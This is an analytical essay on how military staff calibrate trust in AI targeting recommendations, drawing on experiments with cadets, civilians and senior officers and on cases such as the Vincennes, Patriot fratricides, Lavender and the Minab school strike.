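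Some results never appear, as when a commander declines a recommended strike. Others can mislead the staff. From the air, a burnt-out farm truck may look much like a burnt-out launcher, and the staff may record a success unless someone inspects the wreck on the ground.

The Beta formula can roughly show how much this could distort trust. For example, an agent might make 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, to a commander with the same starting values and weights as before. If the commander learns every result, trust ends up at 0.57. If the commander learns of only two of the 20 errors and counts the other 98 recommendations as successes, trust reaches 0.93.

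A commander who checks the system's label against the video and sees people unloading hay learns something about the system's reliability before anyone fires. One who accepts the label without looking has to rely on later reports. Time pressure therefore encourages commanders to accept a recommendation and also deprives them of some of the evidence they would need to judge the next one. Rehearsals with planned failures could supply some of that evidence.

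Easy cases can make the agent look more reliable than it is in hard ones, even when every result is known. If 95 of 100 recommendations concern vehicles in open desert, where the agent is right 98 per cent of the time, and five concern vehicles among farms, where it is right 60 per cent of the time, it will be right about 96 times in all. A commander who relies on that overall record for vehicles among farms will expect an error in one of every 25 recommendations, when the actual rate is two in five. Keeping a separate record for farms would help, but five cases are too few to show much.

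### Blaming the wrong adviser

When several systems contribute to a decision, a bad result also doesn't show which one to distrust. Teerthaa Parakh and Karen Feigh studied this problem in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using the game in which a player commands with one AI adviser for defence and another for attack. Each of the 26 players divided five aircraft between protecting their own aircraft carrier and attacking an enemy carrier. They played six games of up to seven minutes each, making one decision a minute. A scoreboard ran throughout, but the score reflected a series of decisions, so it did not show which one had gone wrong.

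The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered less, and the attack adviser favoured going early.

After a bad game, many players switched from attacking early to attacking late instead of correcting their defence. In effect, they overruled the attack adviser and kept a defence that was losing them points. After a good game, players who attacked early were more likely to keep doing so. Heavy losses also made players more cautious overall, though the best-scoring defence was bolder than the one the adviser recommended.

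Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame. Their reading is reasonable, but they inferred it from what players did, without using the players' trust ratings or their answers about when each adviser was wrong. Someone who has just lost a carrier might hold back aircraft out of caution, without blaming anybody. The best strategy was also only the one that scored highest in these games, and players who departed from the advice early then faced different situations and received different suggestions.

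The same difficulty could arise after a strike on the farmyard. Suppose one system identified the truck, another estimated that the house was empty and a third chose the missile. But the family had returned, and the missile killed them. If the staff blame the system that chose the missile, they will trust it less than they should and still put too much trust in the occupancy estimates.

People make this kind of mistake with much simpler machines. Chaparro Osman and colleagues give the example of someone who blames the computer when a faulty internet connection stops a document from printing. Even with a single adviser, people may recognise that something is wrong without knowing why. Jones and colleagues report that the students who learned that their assistant was always wrong rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. A headquarters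 in the same position would not know whether to retrain its software or look for an enemy who had tampered with it.

### New software and new people

An AI system's track record also becomes less useful when the system changes. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the agent's ability stays constant, as it did in the drone experiment. In war that ability may change, especially under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new AI models.

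A long record can then make people slow to adjust their trust. After 100 straight successes, the commander in the example has α at 102 and β at 2. If an update leaves the agent right only half the time, trust will take another 100 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, to fall to 0.50. Someone who started with the new version at 0.50 would fall to 0.29 after ten recommendations. A commander who knows about the update could discard part of the old record, but would have to guess how much of it still applies.

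Frequent updates can also prevent trust from forming. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) describes interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They came to trust it despite flaws they could readily point out. Inconsistent behaviour and constant attempts to improve the system disrupted this trust by making the system harder to understand and control. The experts also overruled some decisions they knew to be correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being, so a rejected recommendation is not always a sign of distrust.

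An AI agent's users change, as does its software. An officer who has spent a year learning where an agent fails may move to another post and take most of that knowledge along, leaving a successor who knows the agent only by reputation. *TIP* (2023), a model of trust in teams with several people and several robots, draws on research into online marketplaces, where a buyer who has never dealt with a seller can rely on other buyers' experience.

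Reputation works well when the reports behind it are independent, but inside a headquarters they often aren't. If four officers each tell a newcomer about ten successes, the newcomer may count 40 and reach a trust level of 0.95. If all four watched the same ten strikes, the evidence supports only 0.86. Caveats can also get lost as a reputation spreads, so that "excellent in the desert" becomes "excellent".

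### Familiarity and evidence

Trust in an AI system can rise without any new evidence. In a dissertation at the University of Munich, Zhang found that people were especially likely to overrely on AI recommendations in difficult decisions and after repeated interactions with the system. Common ways of explaining the recommendations did not solve the problem. A commander facing a difficult targeting decision in the second month of a campaign would meet both conditions.

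A commander may come to trust an AI system because using it has become routine, or because they have learned how particular recommendations turned out. With routine use, the commander knows the screen, expects the yellow boxes and no longer finds it strange to act on them. This familiarity can feel much the same as trust based on evidence. But an officer with 300 hours on a system and 12 confirmed results has only 12 cases from which to judge its reliability.

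Balis and O'Neill tend to treat familiarity as a benefit, arguing that it naturally builds trust as long as the experience is good. They point to mobile phones, which people trust without knowing how they work. But phone users constantly see whether the phone is working, since a dropped call is obvious at once, while users of a targeting system may never learn that it mislabelled a truck. Balis and O'Neill also warn against habitually trusting a system and then forgetting about it, and that warning seems more relevant to targeting than the phone example.

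Surveys rarely show whether people come to trust AI because they have learned from experience or because they have grown used to it. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), for example, participants rated AI as increasingly reliable over three waves of questions, while their views on data safety and ethical use developed differently. Either explanation could account for the higher reliability ratings. The tools were also improving, so those ratings may have been accurate.

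Researchers could separate the effects of familiarity and evidence on trust by giving two groups the same number of hours with an agent and showing only one group the results. Jones's first two experiments come close to this, though with only five conversations. The group that did not see the results was as trusting at the end as at the start. It rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally.

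### Teams with no record

A newly formed team is not familiar with its AI agent and has no evidence of its own by which to judge it. A staff assembled for a crisis may receive an agent on Monday and have to decide on a strike on Tuesday. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that most concerned how established teams divide work and coordinate. There is little research on how such teams form or how they improve over the long term.

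The closest evidence suggests that new users would follow the agent too readily. Jones's students did so from the first conversation, and in a fourth experiment they followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. But they were answering quiz questions with nothing at stake. A new staff might be more careful when a missile is involved, or might include a few people like Guo and Yang's disbelievers.

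When a system has no track record, users can still trust it because they know and trust the people who made it. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, paratroopers lost confidence in them. The army restored their confidence by having the machine's supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those the machine had packed.

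The random choice made this a fair test, because the supervisor could not pick out a good parachute. But it was a small test, since the supervisor would land safely 99 times out of 100 even if one parachute in 100 were faulty. The jump mainly showed that the person who knew the machine best would risk their own life on it. The developer of a targeting agent cannot show confidence in the same way, because the people at the farm bear most of the risk of a wrong label. Balis and O'Neill also expect borrowed trust to weaken as systems spread and fewer users know the people who built them.

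They therefore argue that trust depends on institutions as well as technology. They identify five points where it can fail: the decision to use AI for a given purpose, the data, the way the system processes the data, its outputs, and the organisation around it. They consider the organisation the hardest of these and perhaps the most important. It includes how a headquarters divides authority, who checks what, and whether people outside the commander's staff can spot a weakness that the commander lacks the expertise to see.

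Balis and O'Neill multiply the levels of trust at five points, so a complete lack of trust at any one of them brings the total to zero. Taken literally, a score of 0.9 at every point would give an overall level of only 0.59. Their paper draws on a literature review and interviews, and offers no measurements to support the multiplication. A hurried commander may also act on a recommendation despite having no trust in the data, so the rule is more useful as advice about when to hesitate than as a description of how people behave.

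Their broader point fits the evidence on missing results. A commander cannot revisit every farm, remember every update or count how often the agent fails in woods, but an organisation can keep records of these things and pass them to the next commander. An organisation can also trust a system too little. NASA, for example, feared the consequences of a failure, so it made little use of its early Mars rovers' autonomous abilities and relied on large teams of engineers to direct them.

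Balis and O'Neill suggest borrowing the idea of continuing airworthiness from aviation, where an aircraft must remain fit to fly throughout its life. An AI system would likewise have to remain trustworthy after its introduction. For a staff that received its agent on Monday, this could mean a current record of how that version had performed, under which conditions, and how many of its results someone had confirmed.

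## How experience and training change reliance on AI advice

Even with a good record of an agent's past performance, the commander still has to judge the case at hand. Hawkins suggested in the Modern War Institute's *The System and the Singularity* that an inexperienced leader may defer to the agent more than "an old hand" would. But there are at least three kinds of experience, and an officer may have one without the others. A colonel who has approved strikes for 20 years has experience with the military task, and may know that launcher crews avoid yards with only one exit. A captain with a computer science degree has experience with AI in general, and knows that a score of 91 doesn't necessarily mean a 91 per cent probability. A lieutenant who has used this agent every day since spring has experience with the particular system, and knows that it often resumes a lost track with the wrong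 vehicle.

Most of the evidence concerns the task and AI in general, and the best military experiment does not separate the two.

### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin, reports an experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and used the wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned the right answer each time. They then had either 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten test pictures. After most of their answers, they saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. Each recommendation was randomly chosen to be right or wrong.

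The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university. The researchers counted errors only on the five easier pictures, where people could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
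| Rejected correct advice, as the researchers counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all these trials, including the half or so in which the advice was right. The estimates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public are about twice as high because they come from a statistical model that used only the trials with wrong advice. Only these estimates measure overreliance in the usual sense. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's background in AI and views of it. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the public, do not overlap, so the gap between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

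The gap between cadets and the public may be wider than it looks, because with only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only people who started with the right one. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If each group did as well on the test pictures as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 10 per cent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35 per cent. These figures are rough because the practice pictures were easier than the test pictures.

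The figures for rejecting correct advice are much harder to interpret. The 229 recorded rejections apparently include many cases in which a cadet kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed, because the researchers counted advice as followed only when someone switched to it. About half the advice in the 516 trials was correct, so 229 true rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, but cadets who were right 77 per cent of the time should already have agreed with most of them.

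The paper describes keeping only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals suggest that this filter was not applied. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier pictures each would produce about 524 trials with AI advice before any filtering, close to the 516 in the table. The researchers also acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. The near-identical 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are therefore poor evidence that cadets are as prone to algorithm aversion as civilians.

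### Whether training made the difference

The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on a short quiz about it. But in the statistical model, neither background in AI nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. The gap between cadets and the public remained after adjusting for both, so something else about the cadets probably accounts for much of it.

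Several other differences between the cadets and the public sample could explain the results. The cadets were 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample, and attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. They were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 whom the course director emailed, and future officers may take more care over identifying enemy aircraft. The researchers argue that the three-year gap between the surveys matters little because the aircraft task did not change. That is reasonable for people's ability to recognise an aircraft's tail, but less so for their attitude to AI, because ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and by 2025 many cadets had presumably seen a chatbot make confident mistakes.

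An academy could test the effect of training by randomly assigning half of a class to take the AI course before the experiment and the rest to take it afterwards.

One result does look like a trained habit. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said testing was still under way. The public sample made almost no distinction. Commanders should want to know how well a system has been tested, but in this experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more likely to be right, so paying attention to the description could not have made the cadets more accurate.

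The experiment also differs from decision-making at a headquarters. The participants were cadets rather than commanders, and they answered before seeing the advice, whereas in targeting the agent's label often comes first. The time limits varied along with the difficulty of the pictures, so the results cannot isolate the effect of having three fewer seconds. The design could not test missed alerts either. An officer who trusts an agent too much may overlook a launcher because the agent never flagged it, but none of the 516 trials made that mistake possible.

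### A little knowledge of AI

The 702 civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on a two-question quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had written programs or used applications they knew to contain AI. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would be wary of it, beginners would rely on it too much, and people with a strong background would be more discerning.

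The results had roughly that shape. In the researchers' model, the chance that someone would switch answers after AI advice was 20 per cent at the lowest level of background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the highest level.

The fall at higher scores is less certain than the rise. The predicted rate, calculated from the model's published coefficients, reaches 16 per cent only at a score of 1. Nobody scored above 0.9, where the predicted rate is about 19 per cent, close to the rate for people with no background. Three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31, and only 25 got both quiz questions completely right. The unadjusted averages also fell after the middle of the range, so the pattern is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from a small group of knowledgeable people.

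Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin place the West Point cadets further along this curve, towards good calibration. The cadets' average score was 0.41. Deference peaks at a score of around 0.2 in the unadjusted averages, which would put the cadets well past the peak, but at about 0.42 in the fitted curve, which would put them at it. The two studies also calculated the score slightly differently. The curve is therefore a weak explanation for the cadets' good results.

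Switching is also an imperfect measure of overreliance, because it counts people who correct a mistake on the AI's advice as well as people who are misled by it. A further analysis by Horowitz and Kahn is more relevant to commanders because it separates the two. Among people who had done badly during practice, only about half of the switches by those with the least AI background led to the right answer, compared with nearly 70 per cent of switches by those with the most. Knowing more about AI seems to have helped these people choose which advice to take.

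People who were better at the task also switched less often after AI advice. Those who got none of the practice pictures right switched more than 25 per cent of the time, while those with perfect practice scores switched 18 per cent of the time. This fits Hawkins's claim, although five practice pictures are a very limited proxy for the experience gained in a military career.

If beginners really are the most deferential, a short introduction to AI could leave officers worse off than no course would, because they would gain confidence before they learned where the systems fail. But the survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. People who seek out news about AI may also already like it more than people who don't.

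### Senior officers and future officers

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers with much longer careers. They were at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, and most were between 36 and 55. The American military draws its generals and admirals from such officers. Nearly 100 of those surveyed gave usable answers.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians it killed, to estimate the effect of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the technology was fully autonomous. It fell to 0.47 when civilian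 deaths were highest. International regulation raised trust, but adoption of the same technology by China or Russia made little difference.

These officers did not trust AI automatically, and their conditions for trusting it were sensible. But Lushenko told them how precise the technology was and how many people it had killed, and a commander looking at the farmyard does not know either of these things. The scenarios also described technology for strikes, intelligence collection and similar missions, so officers never had to accept or reject a specific recommendation.

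A month later, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports that these cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

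This is the closest direct comparison of inexperienced and experienced military people, and the result is in the direction Hawkins expected. It cannot separate the effect of military service from that of age, since the cadets had also grown up with different technology. It also measures trust rather than reliance, and people do not always judge their own reliance accurately. In a study by the National Intelligence University (2023), a US government institution, participants said they relied more on an AI agent when its recommendations were easier to interpret, but their decisions showed no such increase.

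Deference to AI advice may well decline from civilians to cadets to senior officers, but that ordering comes from combining two studies that measured different things. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend repeating their experiment with non-commissioned officers and with mid-career and late-career officers, which would test Hawkins's claim much more directly.

### Experts who dismiss good advice

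Hawkins describes an old hand who "damn well knows better", but veterans can also reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Jennifer Logg of Georgetown University found that national security professionals who regularly made forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result, according to NSI's summary of her talk. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes similar research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice.

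In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people with no tutoring experience followed AI suggestions about tutoring more readily than experienced tutors did. The novices accepted more wrong suggestions but were more accurate overall, because the AI was usually right.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts doing an art task with professionals doing a dermatology task. The professionals were better at resisting wrong AI advice but less likely to accept correct advice when their own answer was wrong. Wrong advice reduced the non-experts' accuracy from 51 to 34 per cent and the professionals' from 51 to 44 per cent. When people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the professionals kept their answer 85 per cent of the time and the non-experts 67 per cent. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, the professionals accepted the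 correction 10 per cent of the time and the non-experts 31 per cent.

The tasks were different, so expertise may not explain the whole contrast. Still, these rates can show why it is hard to say which group a headquarters should prefer. Suppose an officer working alone would classify 700 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, and the agent's errors are unrelated to the officer's. The number correct after seeing the agent's advice would be:

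| How the officer responds to advice | Agent is right 90% of the time | Agent is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Like the dermatology professionals | 717 | 663 |
| Like the non-experts in the art task | 759 | 629 |

The more deferential officer gets 42 more vehicles right than the stubborn one when the agent is good. If the agent is poor, the stubborn officer does better, though both would do better still by ignoring its advice. An officer who moves from the desert to a snowy theatre where the agent has never been used could go from having a good agent to a poor one within a week.

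The totals also give every error equal weight. With the good agent, the deferential officer changes about 23 correct answers to wrong ones, while the stubborn officer changes about 10. If those errors mean firing on farm trucks, a commander might prefer the stubborn officer despite the lower total.

Ideally an officer would accept good corrections from an AI and refuse bad ones, but in the art task, participants who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. Long experience does not guarantee protection against bad advice. Rosbach's veteran pathologists still moved about halfway towards the AI's estimates. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and its cases include aviation and military air defence.

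### Knowing one particular agent

Of the three officers, the lieutenant who knows where this agent loses its tracks has the most specific knowledge. The experiments with cadets, civilians and war college students provide little evidence about that kind of knowledge, because none of the participants had worked with the AI for months; the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes.

The logistics experts who had spent several years with one planning system could readily point out its flaws, which is somewhat encouraging. But Jones's students learned to resist a bad assistant only when they saw the results. The lieutenant's months of use are therefore likely to help most with faults visible on the screen, such as a marker jumping from one truck to another, and much less with wrong labels that looked right.

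This kind of experience also does not grow with rank. A lieutenant may know the agent well, while the colonel who approves the strike has used it only twice. If the colonel's seniority keeps the lieutenant from speaking up, the colonel does not hear from the person best placed to question the recommendation.

### Officers who never learn the task

Today's experienced officers learned to identify vehicles and judge targets before AI agents did it for them. A lieutenant who starts now may reach their rank having rarely done either without help. Even if experienced officers catch errors that beginners miss, their successors may not.

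Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that handing too many mental tasks to a machine can erode a person's ability to operate it responsibly. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* also warns that new military technology gradually replaces human knowledge and skill. Neither measures how much skill officers have lost.

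Some experimental evidence makes the concern plausible. Zhi and colleagues found poorer recall among people who started with a chatbot. This shows reduced learning during one task, not a decline in skill over a career, but it is relevant because an analyst learns what launchers, decoys and farm trucks look like from thousands of cases, and will learn more slowly if they remember less of each one.

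Veteran officers who have let an AI agent do a task for two years may recover their skill quickly with practice, and they have at least some idea of what they have lost. Officers who never learned the task have no skill to recover, and they may find it hard to tell a sound recommendation from a bad one, or to notice what they lack, because the agent supplies a plausible answer every time.

Software changes the kind of practice people get as well as the amount. Suppose an analyst used to identify 40 vehicles a day, or 8,000 in a year of 200 working days. If software handles everything except the 5 per cent of cases it scores as uncertain, the analyst sees 400 a year, nearly all of them difficult. Beginners usually need easy cases to learn what normal looks like. The analyst would also never see the cases that the software gets wrong but scores with high confidence, which are the errors human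 reviewers most need to catch.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. If an agent became reliably better than people at recognising vehicles in every theatre, officers could spend their training on something else, such as judging who is inside. But an armed force that gave up the skill would depend on the agent working even when the enemy jammed its sensors or used new decoys, and would need years to train people in it again.

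The loss could also be hard to notice. If the agent gets 190 of its 200 recommendations right, an officer who catches five of the ten bad ones, without rejecting any good ones, brings the team to 195 correct decisions. If the officer's successor catches only one, the team makes 191. The number of mistakes rises from five to nine, but accuracy falls only from 97.5 to 95.5 per cent, which a headquarters might attribute to bad weather.

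## What military cases show about time and misunderstanding

When an airliner is destroyed or a school is bombed, investigators and reporters try to work out how long people had, what their system showed them, what they took it to mean, and whether more time would have changed the decision. A headquarters can't blame such disasters on bad weather, as it might with a small fall in accuracy. Their findings can be used to test Hawkins's argument against real events. The two oldest cases involve automation that few people would now call AI, but the crews already had to act on a computer's output before they could check it.

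### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, had tracked the plane correctly. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found from the recorded data that the airliner had climbed steadily along a commercial route while transmitting a civilian identification code.

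The ship's captain, William Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, so he relied on what his crew told him about the aircraft.

The crew's mistake began when an operator picked up a signal from the wrong plane, probably one on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military planes shared. The signal contained a code associated with Iranian military aircraft. After the crew decided that the approaching aircraft was an F-14, some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, although their own equipment showed it climbing. Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that they unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit what they expected. Rastogi's formula would represent this as too much weight on prior expectation rather than on a machine's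 advice.

The error was easier to make because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to read its altitude from a small panel and compare that with the previous reading.

Fogarty listed the shortage of time as one of the causes. With another minute, the crew would have received several more altitude readings, but they had already misread the ones they had. Extra time would have helped most if it had gone to someone who had not yet made up their mind, or if the crew had used it to ask the nearby frigate USS Sides, whose captain had judged that the aircraft was no threat.

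Waiting was also dangerous, as Rogers's crew knew. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, with two missiles. The Stark's crew never fired at the jet, and 37 sailors died.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The crew of a Patriot battery, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can have even less time. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to Kuwait when one battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew thought it was coming for them and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

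Talbert (2026) says in *The Triage Trap* that the crews trusted the automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them. The British inquiry into the Tornado describes a crew that had very little information to check the classification against. They had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct link to the wider air picture, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

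The inquiry concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that more time would have helped. The crew would only have had to wait for the software to correct itself, without understanding it any better, though waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

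The case for waiting depended on how often such labels were right. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have given about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, making nearly a third of its warnings wrong. A crew trained to expect a barrage would have had no reason to think its warnings were that unreliable.

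### Lavender in Gaza

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery had little time because they believed that a weapon or an attacking aircraft was about to reach them. Israeli officers reportedly had only seconds to review each suspected militant in Gaza because of how their army organised the work.

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. The officers said the Israeli army approved the use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours.

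The Israeli military denied this account. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts contradict each other about what the software did, but both could be partly true about the review. An army can require an independent examination while its officers, under pressure for more targets, spend 20 seconds on it. The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own habits, so it can't be generalized to the whole army. Talbert calls the reporting "politically contested". As with Maven, logs of review times would help settle how long officers spent on each review.

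If Abraham's sources are right, the check was also poorly suited to catching the errors. Confirming that a target is a man will catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not a policeman whose pattern of calls looks like a fighter's or a man who shares a fighter's name. They described mistakes of both these latter kinds. Extending the same check to ten minutes would not have caught more of them, but using that time to examine the man's other records might have.

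This also makes Lavender a poor example of Hawkins's concern that commanders misunderstand their systems. The officers in Abraham's account knew roughly how often the system was wrong, and someone decided that this error rate was acceptable. If it marked 37,000 people at that rate, about 3,700 of them were not militants. But the officers knew almost nothing about the individual people it marked.

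Talbert uses Lavender to illustrate what he calls the triage trap, in which software decides which options reach a commander. This differs from automation bias, in which a person sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software favours. In a triage trap, the person never sees the other options. A reviewer who receives a name and a button to approve it may have nothing to compare that name with.

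### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Sources differ on the death toll. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, while a separate UN communication cited information that at least 168 had died. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175.

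The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article summarising a Bloomberg investigation, a wall separated the two by 2016, and a 2018 satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website, but American records still listed the site as a military facility.

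One American analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

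The Decoder also repeats a New York Times report that the targeting imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the wall went up and the painted walls and playground appeared. If both dates are right, the imagery's age cannot fully explain the mistake, because the pictures should already have shown a school. Reviewers may have anchored on the label and looked at the image only to confirm the location, or the image may have been too coarse to show the markings.

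The American public learned all this slowly. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. ProPublica reports that President Trump told reporters on 7 March that Iran had done it, without offering evidence. Four days later, a US official confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to the American military. By late October the Pentagon had still not published its findings. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November elections.

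The delay also keeps feedback from reaching people who use Maven. Officers at other headquarters have had to learn about Maven's best-known failure from newspapers.

### Who or what was to blame

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the views of former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance, and had probably been on Central Command's long-standing list. They also said that human analysts had missed the changes in the imagery and the public information about the school, or had failed to add them to the database, and that an internet search might have prevented the strike.

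In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon inquiry, citing people involved in it. According to EconoTimes, these sources said that Maven had used the outdated records and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much and that no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site. Erfan adds that some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

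Erfan writes in his headline that the Pentagon blames AI, but in his summary he also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as causes. His newsletter is openly hostile to the administration. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In both, people left a false record in a database for years. Albergotti's sources argue that AI would probably not have made the mistake, but they mean software that compares new images with old ones or searches the web. In Bloomberg's account, Maven worked from the record it received. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, so their account should carry more weight, but they are anonymous too, and nobody outside the Pentagon can check their claims against the findings. Former officials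 gave O'Connor a similar view eight months into the war. They said the systems mostly did what their programmers intended, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

If some staff did expect Maven to catch old intelligence, they misunderstood the system in the same way as a commander who reads a resemblance score as a probability. One sentence in a training course could have corrected this, but studying the Minab file on the day would not have, however long they spent on it. They were also misinformed, because the database listed a school as a naval facility.

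Lawfare argues that the real fault lies in how the Pentagon selects targets, with or without AI. That fairly describes the database and the missing link to the analyst's note, but it doesn't fully account for staff who relied on a check the software wasn't making. Without such software, people would have had to make the check themselves or go without it.

Congress has so far produced more warnings than findings. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told a hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports. This was probably the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses at that hearing came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment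 and other outside bodies. Such witnesses can explain how hurried approval becomes a formality, but they could not say how long anyone spent on Minab.

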